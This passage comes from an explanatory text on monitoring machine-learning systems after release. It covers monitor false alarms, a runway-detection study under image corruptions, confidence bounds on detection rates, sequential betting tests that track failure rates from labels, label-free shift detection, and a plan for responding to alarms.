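In a million digits, the monitor catches 900 of the 1,000 failures and also flags 19,980 correct answers. About 2.1% of the traffic goes to the fallback, and only 900 of the 20,880 alarms, or about 4%, are for actual failures. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% of correct answers would raise that share to 47%.

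The fallback also makes errors. If clerks misread 0.5% of the digits they receive, they add about 0.0001 to the failure probability, as much as the undetected failures do. For a camera that records 10 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 2% means an alarm every five seconds on average, and a car that braked at each one would be unusable.

### Evaluations on unfamiliar images

Current monitors for difficult vision tasks perform much worse than the one in this example. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) tested three monitors on a network that locates runways in images taken during landing. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted range. The second checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are unusual. The third compares the network's internal values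 with those recorded during correct detections.

The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images, under a strict rule for how closely its box had to match the runway. With all three monitors, undetected errors fell to 10.5% of images, but the monitors also rejected correct results on 31.1%. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, so the accepted results were only slightly more reliable than the full set. The position monitor was little better than chance at finding errors, since the network was wrong on about 22% of the images this monitor rejected, compared with 20% of all images.

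Dario and colleagues then added noise, blur and other disturbances. The table shows some of their findings, converted into the shares of wrong and correct results that each monitor rejected.

| Images | Network errs on | Image monitor: wrong rejected | Image monitor: correct rejected | Internal monitor: wrong rejected | Internal monitor: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
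| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

Under strong noise, the image monitor rejected everything, which is safe but makes the system unusable. The internal monitor rejected nearly half of the correct results but hardly any of the wrong ones.

Noise that disrupts a network's internal values also disrupts a monitor that relies on them. As with redundant networks, the failure probabilities of the network and monitor therefore can't simply be multiplied. If bad weather raises the network's failure probability to 0.01 and lowers the monitor's detection rate to 30%, the probability of an undetected failure rises from 0.0001 to 0.007.

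*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that EASA's guidance distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation. The paper proposes rejecting an answer when the internal features that normally support it are absent. This check could catch an error on an image that looks normal, but it depends on the network's own internal values.

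### Certifying the monitor

A monitor's detection rate is estimated from a sample of failures, so it needs a confidence bound, just as the network's failure probability does. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor that tracks objects over time caught 29 of 31 silent failures, such as a nearby pedestrian disappearing from the network's output while still in the scene. The observed detection rate is 93.5%, but its exact binomial lower bound at 95% confidence is 81%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, from which the paper derives an upper limit of 3.6% on the false alarm rate.

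A tester needs 29 independent failures, all caught by the monitor, to support a detection rate of 90%. If the network fails once in 1,000 inputs, producing those failures takes about 29,000 labelled inputs. Testing the network and monitor together takes nearly the same number, since 29,956 inputs without an undetected failure support an upper limit of 0.0001 on the rate of undetected failures. The joint test is better because it needs no assumption about how the network's failures and the monitor's are related. Deliberately corrupting images produces failures faster, but the resulting detection rate applies only to those corruptions.

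The tester must set the monitor's threshold before this test, using other data. *Monitizer* (2024) automates the choice, for example by finding the monitor that detects the largest share of noisy images while staying within a limit on false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets the threshold to guarantee a limit on the miss rate, which is the probability that the monitor raises no alarm during an unsafe sequence of outputs. The measured miss rates stayed within the limit, but a low limit led to many false alarms. The guarantee assumes that future failures resemble those in the calibration data.

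### Tracking failures with labels

Neither a drift test nor a monitor measures the current failure rate, which requires true labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper bound $U$ on the failure rate from a labelled sample taken before release. In operation, every new label updates a lower bound $L_t$ on the average failure rate so far. The program raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is an increase that the operator is willing to tolerate.

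$L_t$ must be an adaptive bound, like the one in PRoA, because the program checks after every label. An adaptive bound keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit.

Some of the most sensitive bounds use a betting argument. For a fixed limit of $\theta = 0.001$, the operator starts with a capital of 1, multiplies it by 10 after each failure, and multiplies it by about 0.991 after each correct answer. As long as the failure probability is at most $\theta$, the capital doesn't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however often the operator checks.

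If the failure probability is 0.01, the capital reaches 20 after about 275 labels on average. Detecting a failure probability of 0.002 requires a smaller bet, which multiplies the capital by 2 after each failure and by 0.999 after each correct answer, and takes more than 8,000 labels. An office that labels 200 random digits a day would need less than two days in the first case and about six weeks in the second. For settings where errors are much more common, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the average delay grows with the inverse square of the increase in risk.

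A long good record also delays the alarm. After 1,000 correct answers in a row, the capital in the first bet is about 0.0001, and it takes at least six failures to raise it to 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at every label and raise an alarm when any test reaches its target. False alarms will then occur eventually. A target of 20 guarantees only that they are at least 20 labels apart on average, so an operator might choose a target of 100,000. Detecting a rise in the failure rate to 0.01 then takes around 900 labels.

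The labels must come from a random sample of the traffic. Customer complaints aren't a random sample, because customers don't notice every error. Late labels are acceptable if their arrival doesn't depend on whether the network was right, but they delay the alarm. The hospital network that Nguyen and colleagues monitored predicts death within 14 days, so an operator must wait up to two weeks to learn whether a prediction was correct.

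A single-input monitor provides some labels without extra work, because people already check the inputs it flags. If the post office reads 100,000 digits a day, clerks check the 2,088 that the example monitor flags and find 90 real failures. If that number doubled, the change would be obvious within a day. The operator still has to sample accepted digits, because the clerks never see the failures that the monitor misses.

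### Estimates without labels

If new labels are unavailable, the operator can reweight old results to match the new inputs, as in the earlier calculation for an office with many 8s. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged. For the post office, this means the new 8s must be as easy to read as the old ones.

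Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first model's errors. They use labelled data to choose a threshold for the predicted error, and raise an alarm when the share of inputs above it has grown too much, again using bounds that allow continuous checking. Their error predictors were inaccurate, explaining less than 30% of the variation in the errors. Even so, in simulated operation, usually no more than a quarter of the inputs selected were false positives, and the method found between 40% and 90% of the inputs with high errors.

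The false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that low-error inputs above the threshold don't become more common in operation. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their experiments, but an operator without labels can't check whether the assumption holds. This kind of estimate gives the operator good reason to collect labels quickly, but it can't reliably replace them.

### Responses to alarms

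The operator should decide before release what each signal will trigger, because it is harder to agree to stop a system once people depend on it.

| Signal | Immediate action | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags one input | Use the fallback for that input | Record the true label |
| The share of flagged inputs rises | Check that the fallback can handle the load | Look for a common condition, such as rain |
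| A drift test raises an alarm | Label a random sample of recent inputs | Retest on the new distribution |
| Failures concentrate in one condition | Exclude that condition from the operating domain | Retrain, then test the condition separately |
| The lower bound on the failure rate exceeds $\theta$ | Withdraw the network | Return it only after a new release test |

A drift alarm alone rarely justifies withdrawing the network, since the change may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that look most typical of the change and checking the network's accuracy on them. This can reveal harm with few labels, but those inputs are not a random sample, so they can't be used for a new bound. Dong and colleagues propose that operators keep estimating the main quantities in their reliability model, so that a change in the operational profile would lead to a new estimate of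 the failure probability.

Narrowing the operating domain can be very effective when a few inputs cause most of the failures. In the earlier mix of neat, slanted and faint digits, sending all the faint ones to clerks would lower the network's failure probability from 1.02% to 0.022%, but the clerks would have to read 10% of the digits. The scanner would have to detect faint digits reliably, and the rule it uses would need its own test.
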